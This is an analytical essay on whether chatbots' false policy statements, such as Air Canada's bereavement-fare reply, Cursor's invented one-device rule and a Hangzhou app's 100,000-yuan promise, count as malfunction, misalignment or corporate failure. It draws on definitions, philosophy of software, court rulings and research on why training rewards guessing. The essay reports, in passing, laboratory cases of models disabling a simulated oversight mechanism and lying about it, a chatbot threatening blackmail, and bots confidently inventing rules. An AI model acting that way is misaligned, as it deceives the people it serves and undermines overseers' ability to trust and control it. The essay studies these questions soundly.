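Shah and colleagues focus mainly on harms to humanity as a whole, but they intend these categories to apply to AI harms in general. They warn that the categories are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and explain in a footnote that their definition of misalignment relies on a "very expansive notion of what it means to know something". The definition includes a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias and one trained to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good. A system can therefore be misaligned in their sense without hiding anything.

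### Verdicts on the two cases

If Air Canada's chatbot printed a stored reply, as its date suggests, it was not misaligned on any of these definitions. Such a program could print only sentences that someone had entered, and it had no understanding of fares. Christiano's definition, read literally, might still classify it as misaligned, since a program that isn't trying to do anything isn't trying to do what we want. But he has said that alignment may stop being a meaningful concept for very simple systems.

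If a language model wrote the reply, the verdict depends on whether the model had been given the correct rule. The link to the "Bereavement travel" page shows that the software could point to that page, but not that the model had received the page's text. If the model had received the text and misread it, the three definitions would disagree, although they agree about the stored reply. Under the Codex test this would be misalignment, provided that the model was able to read the page properly, because a customer who asks an airline about refunds plainly wants the real rule. For Shah and colleagues it would probably be a mistake, since a model that has misread a page does not know that its answer is false. For Christiano the model would be aligned as long as it was trying to get the rule right.

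A language model almost certainly wrote the Cursor email. One of its two claims was that the logouts were expected behaviour. The company was still investigating them when Truell replied on Reddit, so the correct explanation was probably not in any document the bot could have searched. The bot therefore had little chance of getting this claim right, and "mistake" seems the right word for it.

The other claim was that a one-device rule existed. The right reply to this required no knowledge of the bug. The bot could have written that it had found no such rule, or passed the customer to a person. Any recent language model can write such a reply, so the first condition of the Codex test is easy to meet. The classification therefore depends on the second condition, which is whether the model could tell questions it had an answer to from those it didn't. If it could, Sam's email counts as misalignment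 under the test, even if the model had no plan to mislead anyone. If it couldn't, the email was an incompetent answer. Anysphere has published nothing that would settle this, and may not know the answer itself.

The other two definitions need facts that are even harder to get. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, much depends on how broadly the footnote is read, because a trained leaning towards confident answers might count as an "instinctive" bias. Christiano's definition requires knowing what the model was trying to do, which nobody can read directly from a log. He has conceded that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He also rejects treating the training objective as the motive, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but that does not make fitness their motive.

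The definitions also refer to different people's wishes. Christiano refers to what "we" want, OpenAI's researchers to what the user would prefer, and Shah and colleagues to what the developer intended. The difference probably does not matter in these two cases, since the customer, the deployer and the developer all had reason to want the chatbot to state the rule correctly. It would matter if a deployer had told its chatbot to discourage claims.

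### Malfunction as the wider category

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, does not treat malfunction and misalignment as alternatives, as the discussion so far has done. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions are divided into reliability challenges, such as fabricated information and flawed code, and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report discusses misalignment as something that makes loss of control more likely. Under this classification, an AI system that lied to its developers and resisted being shut down would be malfunctioning.

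The bereavement case appears in the part on reliability. A table of documented failures includes, under hallucination, "Citing non-existent reduced fare policies for bereaved passengers". The table does not name the airline, though the description fits Moffatt's case almost exactly. (Air Canada did have a reduced fare for bereaved passengers. What did not exist was the right to claim it after travelling.)

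Classifying the case as a reliability failure does not rule out misalignment, because the report's definitions of the two overlap. Reliability is the extent to which a system "functions as intended by the developer or user", while a misaligned system has "a propensity to exhibit behaviours that conflict with the intentions" of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A support bot that regularly invented rules would be both unreliable and misaligned by these definitions. The report also uses the term "misaligned" broadly. It applies it to an early version of a leading chatbot, which told a user that it could blackmail, threaten and expose them, "in the sense that it produced outputs no one intended". Nobody intended Sam's email either. If unintended output is enough, regardless of what a bot knew or wanted, then the Cursor bot was misaligned, and so was Air Canada's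 if a language model wrote the reply.

This reading has limits. One false sentence is weak evidence of a propensity, and the number of customers who received Sam's rule is unknown. The chatbots fit the report's looser wording, but under its stricter definition misaligned systems "have goals that conflict with the intentions" of the people around them, and neither case offers any evidence of a goal.

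One of the report's examples shows that a system can be misaligned while understanding very little. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The report attributes this to misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong general lesson from its training. A language model trained on thousands of subscription terms that answers a question about logouts with a typical rule looks rather similar. But the comparison works only if the correct rule was available to Cursor's bot, as the coin was to the agent, and it may not have been.

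Both chatbots malfunctioned in the sense used in this report, but a malfunction in that sense could still involve misalignment. The majority disagrees with someone who suspects misalignment only if it means, more narrowly, that no aim led to the error.

### How researchers have classified the Air Canada reply

Two recent papers classify the Air Canada case, but neither establishes the narrower claim. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines how organisations respond to AI failures, using 9,705 entries from three public collections of incidents. It discusses Air Canada under the heading "Customer-Facing and Public Chatbot Misinformation", alongside Google's chatbot Bard, which wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system.

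The heading describes the kind of product that gave false information, and the paper's taxonomy classifies what people did afterwards, such as the tribunal's order to pay. The entry for "failure mechanism" only repeats what the chatbot told the customer. Popchanovska and colleagues state that their study does not systematically establish causes.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) defines hallucination formally and uses Air Canada as its first real-world example. In simplified notation, let *D* be the set of claims a well-informed person could draw from the company's documents, and *A* the set of claims a reader would take from the chatbot's answer. The answer is sound if everything in *A* is also in *D*, written *A* ⊆ *D*. A hallucination is any claim in *A* that is not in *D*.

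They distinguish two ways the airline's chatbot could have failed. It might have replaced the correct rule with an invented one, or given both. In either case *A* contains something that *D* does not, so both are hallucinations. Their labels for the real and invented rules appear to be swapped, but this does not affect the logic. An incomplete answer can still be sound. A refusal to answer is also sound, because it makes no claims and the empty set is a subset of every set.

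Floridi and colleagues' definition of hallucination measures answers against the documents, which they accept can contain untruths. If Air Canada's collection still included an old page with a 90-day window, the chatbot's reply would follow from the documents and would not be a hallucination, even though it was false. Floridi and colleagues assume that a language model invented the rule, which the tribunal's ruling does not establish.

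The definition also does not distinguish an error from a lie. A model that had read the correct policy and deliberately told the customer something else would produce a claim outside *D*. Another example from Floridi and colleagues is the support bot of the payments company Klarna, which answered a question about writing Python code. Its answer was correct but had no basis in the company's support documents, so it counts as the same kind of failure as an invented refund rule. "Hallucination" in this sense describes how an answer relates to a set of documents, not why the model gave it. Floridi and colleagues do address the cause, calling such failures "intrinsic to this architecture, not mere implementation bugs", which is closer to saying that nothing malfunctioned.

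### Who has to prove what

The main objection to the majority view is that it assumes the bots did not know their statements were false, which nobody has shown. Neither company disclosed how its bot produced the false sentence. Nobody has looked for signs of intent in these cases, so the lack of such signs does not show that there was no intent.

This is a fair point about the evidence. The absence of any sign counts against an aim only if an aim would probably have left one. In terms of probability, the silence of the record changes the odds of an aim by the ratio

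P(no sign, if there was an aim) / P(no sign, if there was none).

The published records on Moffatt and Sam are so thin that they would probably contain no evidence that either chatbot had an aim of its own, even if it did. The absence of such evidence therefore barely changes the odds. Someone who thought beforehand that one in a thousand false policy statements served such an aim would have little reason to change that estimate after reading those records.

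But the objection doesn't change the starting odds, which are the real basis for treating malfunction as the default. Ordinary errors are very common, as Liu and colleagues' comparison of five models showed. There was much less evidence of deception by AI systems when these two bots were running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers research published before December 2025, and the deceptive behaviour it describes comes mostly from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. Models that behaved this way typically failed at something basic or got caught. There is no reason to think that an airline's website chatbot in 2022, or an email filter in April 2025, was better at deception.

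Saying that a chatbot had an aim is also an additional claim, and whoever makes it should supply the evidence. Nothing known about these two cases meets the conditions that Shi, Zhang and colleagues set for strategic deception. Without a requirement like this, one could allege intent behind any wrong answer from a chatbot.

The default is a rule for diagnosing past incidents, but it would be a poor guide to what a company should let its next system do. Shah and colleagues argue that the most severe harms call for precautions before there is clear evidence, because waiting to observe such harms would be too dangerous. They recommend treating a powerful AI system as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. A refund agent is much less powerful than the systems they have in mind, but a company that lets one make payments unsupervised is also assuming more than the lack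 of any sign of intent can justify.

The case for assuming a malfunction by default should also weaken as models improve. OpenAI's researchers expected the kind of misalignment they found in Codex to get worse with capability, because a more capable model can fall further short of what it is able to do. Incompetence is a good explanation when a model often misreads policy pages, but it becomes a worse one as those misreadings become rare.

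The presumption of malfunction is very strong for Air Canada's chatbot, which probably could not read a policy page at all. The presumption is weaker for Cursor's chatbot, and the text that the model received before it wrote Sam's email could alone confirm or overturn it.

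## The view that the model worked as built and the company failed

On a third view, the software did what its makers built it to do, and the company failed by putting it in front of customers. People who call Sam's email a malfunction and people who suspect a hidden aim both assume instead that something went wrong inside the chatbot. Some philosophers reach the third view by asking what it takes for a program to malfunction. Courts reach only the conclusion that the company failed. They ask who is responsible for a false statement, which they can usually decide without knowing what happened inside the chatbot.

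### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish two ways a manufactured thing can go wrong. It dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. It misfunctions when it does its job but also has an unwanted effect, like a film camera that took good pictures but overheated and could burn the person holding it.

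Whether a device is dysfunctional depends on how it compares with others of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if it hits as often as similar guns. A single miss also proves little, because dysfunction is about what a device can do, and even an anti-aircraft missile in good working order sometimes misses.

Physical objects of one type differ because factories make mistakes and parts wear out, but copies of a program do not differ in this way. If one copy gives a wrong result on sound hardware, every other copy does too, so none is a defective example of its type. Suppose a programmer means to multiply two numbers, *x* × *y*, but writes code that adds them. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero hold that one should judge the finished program against *x* + *y*, the function it computes. It computes that function perfectly, so the error is the programmer's.

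They argue that a copy cannot misfunction either, since there is no normal copy to compare it with. In 2008 an update to the game EVE Online included a file with the same name as the operating system's start-up file, and thousands of computers would no longer start. Every copy of the update had this fault, so they trace it to the design.

That leaves one loose sense in which software can malfunction. A whole type of program misfunctions if it has a harmful side effect that a comparable type could avoid. For example, a word processor that restarts whenever someone indents a paragraph in a right-to-left language misfunctions if a rival program handles the same steps without restarting. The alternative must be about as useful and available without extraordinary effort. For a long time no comparable car ran without exhaust fumes, so a polluting car was working properly. As clean cars become common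 at similar prices, people may start to regard the same fumes as a misfunction.

If Air Canada's chatbot was scripted, this account fits the case very well. Any copy of the chatbot would have given the same stored reply, and the mistake would have been the fault of whoever was responsible for the wording.

A language model is a harder case than the adding program, where one can point to the wrong symbol. Nobody at Anysphere or at the model's developer wrote a line of code that produces a one-device rule. The rule came from numbers set in training, together with the prompt, the customer's email, any documents the bot had retrieved and a partly random choice of words. The same copy might answer a customer correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon, and comparing copies with each other does not capture that variation.

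De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the claim that every software failure without a hardware fault is a design error. They argue that this claim wrongly assumes that software is a self-contained unit and that engineers completely control a machine's behaviour through software. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault, and running it involves the actions of many people. Its performance can therefore worsen without a hardware failure or a design error.

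Their argument concerns software in general, but a support chatbot is an extreme example of what they describe. One company may train the model and another may run the search software, while the deployer's staff write the documents and the customer asks the question. None of them designed the answer. The claim that the model "worked as built" requires a design detailed enough to specify the right output, and no such design exists for a language model.

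### A process indifferent to truth

Scientific American's opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* makes a second philosophical argument, this one specific to language models. It objects to the word "hallucination" because the word suggests a lapse in something that normally works. When Macbeth sees a dagger that is not there, his eyes fail at a task they usually perform well. According to the article, a language model predicts which words are likely to come next and never had the task of representing the world. Nothing in the prediction process checks whether the resulting sentence is true.

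The article therefore proposes the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. A liar wants to hide the truth and so has to pay attention to it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. A language model produces true and false answers by the same process, so it is "bullshitting even when it says true things". On this account, a model that invents a refund rule hasn't broken down, and stating a rule correctly is at most a lucky success.

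The modest form of the argument does not depend on machines having minds, since a program that cannot care about anything cannot care about truth. A stronger form holds that a chatbot also misleads people about what it is, because its designers built it to sound like a speaker with beliefs. Cursor's "Sam" seems to fit the stronger form well, but the company presumably chose the name.

The article also warns that treating the program as an agent may shift blame away from the people who made it and the people who use it. If an airline says its chatbot "hallucinated", the error sounds like something that happened to the chatbot, and the airline's decision to let a text predictor answer questions about refunds gets less attention.

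A chatbot may have malfunctioned even if the same process produced its true and false answers. A kitchen scale with a worn sensor gives right and wrong weights by the same mechanism, and the wrong ones are still errors because people made the scale to weigh things. The conclusion that a false refund rule is not an error also depends on assuming that stating true rules was never the system's job.

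The article also overstates how indifferent a deployed chatbot is to the truth. In the tests of simulated bank agents and of the consumer-complaints chatbot, models did better when they had the relevant documents. A model that predicts likely text will often predict the correct rule if its input includes the correct page. Its answers do track the truth, though not closely enough. How closely depends partly on what training rewarded after the prediction stage, and the article mentions that training only briefly.

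### Judging the product instead of the model

Both arguments are open to the objection that the system should be judged as customer support rather than as a text predictor. Anysphere offered its customers a support address, and whatever answered the emails was supposed to explain how Cursor works. By that standard, the email about a one-device limit was a failure, even if every component ran as designed.

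Floridi, Fresco and Primiero leave room for this reply because they make every verdict relative to a chosen level of description. They write that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, the individual cameras would not be dysfunctional for their type, but one could call the model dysfunctional as a camera. Similarly, a bot that invents login rules might be typical of its product line and still be a bad support bot.

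They also exclude improvised uses. A telephone that fails to hold a door open is not malfunctioning, because nobody designed it for that. A defender of the model could argue that using a language model as a source of company policy is similarly improvised. This would have been reasonable a few years ago, when most language models were general text generators and companies were experimenting with them. The argument is much weaker now that vendors sell agents specifically for customer service, because a use that the designer intends is a proper use.

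The test of avoidability can be applied to the product. By that test, Cursor's type of bot misfunctioned in the loose sense if Anysphere could have had, in April 2025 and without extraordinary effort, a comparable support bot that did not invent rules. A bot that wrote "I can't find a rule about this" and forwarded the email to a person would have been nearly as useful. The verdict can change with the technology, because a company has less excuse for treating invented rules as an unavoidable by-product when reliable alternatives become cheaper.

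Courts must answer a similar question in negligence cases, where they decide whether a company took reasonable care, and a Chinese court recently had to do so in a case about a chatbot.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The case concerned a general-purpose chat app that ran on its provider's own language model. The most detailed account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), roughly "the country's first tort suit over a generative-AI hallucination", in 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province. A man surnamed Liang registered for the app in March 2025. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When Liang corrected and reproached it, the app insisted that the campus existed and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong.

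Liang then gave the app admissions information from the university's website. The app admitted the error and suggested that he sue for compensation in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, an English-language news report, places the promise after Liang had presented his proof. The order matters because a conditional offer is a way of insisting on the claim if it comes before the proof, but is closer to an apology if it comes after. The Chinese account is more detailed, and "if I am wrong" makes more sense while the point is still in dispute.

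The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect. Some accounts date the decision to 2026 because newspapers covered the case in January.

Liang first argued that the app had promised to pay. Under Chinese law, a promise binds a person only if it is that person's declaration of intent, an outward expression of the will to be bound. 浙江法治报 lists four reasons why the court found no such declaration. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot make a declaration itself or deliver one as anyone's agent, representative or messenger. The provider had not used the model to set or convey its own intentions. Neither ordinary social understanding nor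 business custom gave Liang good grounds to rely on a randomly generated promise. And there was no evidence that the provider had ever indicated it was willing to be bound by the model's output.

Only the first reason applies to every chatbot. The other three depend on the circumstances and could easily turn out differently for a shop's refund agent. A shop that gives an agent a refund tool and lets it tell customers what they will receive is using software to convey its decisions, so customers have good grounds to rely on what the agent says. The ruling therefore does not establish that companies may ignore their support bots' promises.

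Liang's second argument was that the false information had harmed him. The court had to decide whether the provider was liable for any harmful error (strict liability) or only for a careless one. Manufacturers of defective products are strictly liable in China, but the court classified the app as a service, so Liang had to prove fault. It reasoned that such an app has no single specific purpose and no workable standard for quality inspection, that its text is not normally highly dangerous, and that the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what it generates. The court also thought strict liability might hold back the industry.

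He was claiming purely economic harm, namely a missed chance to apply, the cost of checking the information and the cost of pursuing the claim. For harm of that kind false information is not unlawful in itself, so the question was whether the provider had breached a duty of care. The court described three duties:

1. The provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
2. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a specific warning at the right moment where major interests are at stake.
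3. It must take the measures that are usual in the industry to make answers more accurate.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case for the newspaper, explains that the first is a duty to achieve a result, while the duty concerning accuracy is only one to make a proper effort. The court found that the provider had done enough by displaying warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and by using retrieval-augmented generation. CTILS adds that the court would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

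The claim would have failed even if the provider had been careless. Liang produced no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or suffered any other loss, and the court found that the false information had not materially influenced his decisions. This is unsurprising, since he disputed the information in the same conversation.

### Why Moffatt won and Liang lost

The two cases had little in common except a false statement, so the rulings do not necessarily conflict, even though one held the company liable for its chatbot and the other did not.

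| | Air Canada | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Help channel on the seller's own website | General-purpose app |
| Subject of the false statement | The airline's own refund rule | Another institution's campus |
| Basis of the claim | Misstatement of a rule | A promise to pay, and misleading information |
| Effect on the user | Bought tickets at the full fare | None proven |
| Evidence of care | None that satisfied the tribunal | Warnings and retrieval |
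| Outcome | C$812.02 for Moffatt | Claim dismissed |

Reliance probably made the greatest difference. Moffatt spent money because of what the chatbot had told them, while Liang could not show that he had done anything differently. Reliance was one of the five things the claim required, so Moffatt would also have lost without it.

The subject of the statement matters nearly as much. Air Canada wrote its own refund rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them. The provider in Hangzhou receives questions on every subject, and CTILS reports that the court considered checking every answer for accuracy technically unfeasible. If the app had misdescribed the provider's own subscription terms, it would have been much harder to argue that users could not reasonably rely on the answer.

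The claims also differed, because Liang wanted the court to treat the chatbot's words as the provider's commitment, whereas Moffatt needed only compensation for careless misinformation. A person who relies on a false promise may therefore have a better case for having been misled than for enforcing the promise.

### Rulings in Germany

The closest later counterpart to *Moffatt* is a decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic, had a chatbot on its website that booked appointments and answered questions. According to *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026), the chatbot described the two doctors who manage the company as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and in aesthetic medicine, titles they did not hold. A consumer association sued under the law against unfair competition, and the court ordered the company to stop making the claims.

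*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court held the doctors responsible regardless of what data was used to train the chatbot or inform its answers. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they took every reasonable precaution. The forecast is plausible, but *Moffatt* does not quite support it. Rivers treated a lack of reasonable care as necessary for liability, although he inferred it from very little evidence. Air Canada might have won if it had shown that it tested its chatbot properly.

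Sixteen days after the Hamm decision, a regional court in Munich ruled on a different kind of product, Google's AI Overviews, which are short generated answers that appear above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's shop together with the German word for "scam". The answer began by confirming the suspicion and associated the publisher and a subsidiary with companies that trick people into subscriptions. None of the pages it linked to mentioned such a connection, and the first one listed, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers at all. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), a marketing trade press article, describes the court's reasoning in detail.

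German courts have long treated a search engine as an intermediary, which is liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to the overviews because they presented the material in Google's own words and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court also pointed out that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since no website had made the false statements. According to the editors' headnotes to the published judgment, LG München I (2026), the overviews are the search company's own content. The court issued an interim injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. In June, Google was preparing to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

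Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a reader may take a self-contained statement at face value, and that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every answer. In Hangzhou, by contrast, the warnings had counted in the provider's favour.

The two courts also disagreed about control. The Hangzhou court excused the provider partly because it could not foresee what its model would generate, while the Munich court held Google responsible because Google alone controls the algorithms. Both descriptions are accurate, since a company can choose and adjust a model without being able to predict its next sentence. The cases differ in how feasible it was to check the answers. An overview summarises a handful of pages, and the Munich court thought Google was perfectly able to compare it with them. A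 support bot's answers can be checked in a similar way, because the company's rulebook is limited and the company wrote it.

One passage in the Munich judgment resembles the argument about bullshit. The court gave the overview's negative opinion of the publishers less protection than it would give a person's opinion, partly because it expressed nobody's conviction and was "the result of an algorithm". The Scientific American article treats the lack of conviction as a reason to look past the machine to the people behind it, and the court drew much the same conclusion.

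In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees these decisions as part of a convergence among German courts. A Hamburg court had applied the law on personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication in September 2025. In the same month, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

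A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm DLA Piper notes that the company may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault. As of June 2026, the firm knew of no American decision on a company's support chatbot comparable to those in Canada and Germany.

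### Who pays, and what failed

A court can hold a company responsible for its chatbot while knowing almost nothing about how it works, which greatly helps customers. Moffatt had no lawyer and no access to Air Canada's software. If claimants had to prove whether a false statement came from an expired page, a failed search or a hidden objective, hardly anyone could bring a small claim.

Liability may also help with diagnosis indirectly, by giving the company a financial reason to investigate. The company is best placed to do so because it has the logs, the documents and the system prompt, or can demand them from its supplier. But the strength of the incentive depends on the amount. C$812.02 would not cover much engineering time, so an airline might sensibly pay the occasional claim and change nothing. A possible fine of €250,000 for each repetition is a stronger incentive.

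A company can have a strong incentive to fix its system and still not know what to repair. In the Munich case, the disputed texts had disappeared by the time of the judgment, and Google attributed this to a revision through machine learning. According to LG München I, searches now produced an overview that expressly warned against confusing the publishers with the dubious company. The court was not satisfied, because the algorithms in use could not reliably rule out a recurrence. It could forbid the false statements, but it could not determine whether Google had removed their cause or only the latest false statements themselves.

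The Hangzhou ruling has the opposite weakness, since it could reward precautions that did not work. The provider used retrieval, but the app kept giving false information about the campus until Liang supplied the correct information. The court had to decide whether the provider had made a reasonable effort, not why that effort had failed. A company that treats the ruling as a checklist could therefore reduce its legal risk by adding warnings and retrieval, even if its chatbot was wrong just as often.

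"The company failed" is also too broad to guide a repair. The company may have left an old page in the collection, written a misleading prompt, skipped its tests or bought an unsuitable model. In the last case the fault may lie largely with the developer, although a customer will normally sue the deployer. De Haas's summary of his paper with Houkes similarly concludes that there is generally no "single, clear answer" to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it. A court still has to hold someone responsible, and can do so fairly without establishing what failed or why.

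The philosophical half of the view has a more serious problem, which is that no output can count against a program judged only by the function it actually computes. If training had taught a refund agent to mislead customers whenever this made them close the chat sooner, every copy would do it, the hardware would be sound, and by the reasoning about *x* × *y* and *x* + *y* the agent would be working exactly as built. So would an agent that had merely misread a page. The theory puts both in the same class as the program that adds instead of multiplying, so it cannot be used to tell malfunction from misalignment.

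It does direct attention to the design, though, and most of a language model's design happens in training. The bot could have learned to state a rule instead of reporting that it had found none, even if nobody at Anysphere wanted that. If training had made confident answers more likely than admissions of ignorance, Sam's email was the expected result, and correcting Cursor's help pages would not have removed the tendency.

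## The view that training taught the model to prefer a confident answer

If training did make confident answers more likely than admissions of ignorance, one can argue that confabulation is itself a small misalignment. Developers wanted truthful answers, including "I don't know" when the model has nothing to go on, but training rewarded something slightly different, and the model learned that instead. This argument doesn't require that the model planned to mislead anyone. On this view, Sam did the wrong task well when it emailed the customer a clear, plausible, official-sounding explanation, the kind of answer that tests and raters tend to score well.

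### Made-up facts as an early alignment problem

The idea is older than ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a text predictor, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They list "making up facts" among the unintended behaviours of language models, alongside toxic text and ignored instructions. They say all of these occur because predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They therefore call the text-prediction objective "misaligned". Paul Christiano, whose own definition of alignment allows an aligned model to make honest mistakes, co-wrote the paper.

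Their remedy had three steps. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly. The result depends on which answers the contractors preferred, and a preferred answer is not always true.

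After feedback training, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This counts against any simple claim that feedback training causes confabulation. But half of the problem remained, and one choice that Ouyang and colleagues mention may have contributed. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, they prioritized helpfulness during training, and asked the contractors to put the other two first only in the final evaluation.

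### Why predicting text produces some false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-developed version of the argument. Its first half covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and proves that a model trained this way will make some false statements even if its training text contains none.

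The main example is birthdays. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names to dates, so a model cannot work out a birthday that its training text never mentioned. It could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but then it would be very bad at predicting text, which is what this stage trains it to do.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The judge faces a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. They then show that

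error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny when there are hundreds of wrong answers for each right one. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies, and ordinary pretraining reduces it towards zero. If a model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays, then at least roughly 20% of the birthday statements it writes will be false.

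For facts without a pattern, they derive a rule of thumb from Alan Turing's work on sampling. If many items in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many more. So the rate of false statements should be roughly at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear so often.

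Company rules, like birthdays, are arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from general knowledge. An airline could set a time limit of 30 days or 90, and a small software company's device limit may appear on one forum page or nowhere.

This half of the argument supports the malfunction view, since a model that only predicts text has no preference for confidence over doubt. It also applies only to models fresh from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could in principle teach a model to do something similar, so the question is why it hasn't fully done so.

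### Why common grading rewards a guess

Their answer is that developers grade models like students in an exam where a blank earns nothing. Suppose the imaginary airline's chatbot has found a page on the discount that gives no deadline, and its best guess, 90 days, is 20% likely to be right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the guess is worth

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2,

while "I don't know" is worth 0. The guess wins, and it would still win if it were only 1% likely to be right.

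Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, where *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers. With *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2), and the same guess is worth

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2.

Abstaining now has a higher expected score than guessing. More generally, a guess with probability *p* of being right has a positive expected score only if *p* is greater than *t*.

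"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may place an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with factual errors.

A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns of the table below apply the proposed penalties to the paper's results, per 100 questions.

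| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Usual score | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |

o4-mini scores higher under the usual grading, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Retrieval does not remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing when the search finds no clear answer. Cursor's bot was probably in that position.

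The argument is weakest where it links the tests to the training. A leaderboard does not adjust a model's internal numbers. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claim is that these scores influence which data, methods and models developers choose.

In an experiment in the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Judging by the published scores, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the change. This shows that developers have an incentive to favor guessing, but not that any developer acted on it. OpenAI's published guidelines rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and GPT-5-mini declined most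 of the questions, so at least one developer has resisted the pressure from leaderboards.

### When feedback rewards pleasing answers

Experiments on human feedback provide more direct evidence. The early work concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the facts. Shi and colleagues, citing a study by Sharma and colleagues, say that models learn to agree because training reinforces answers that agree.

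Raters can also reward confidence without meaning to. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people assessed chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted well-written but wrong answers as credible. A model trained on ratings like these learns to produce those features.

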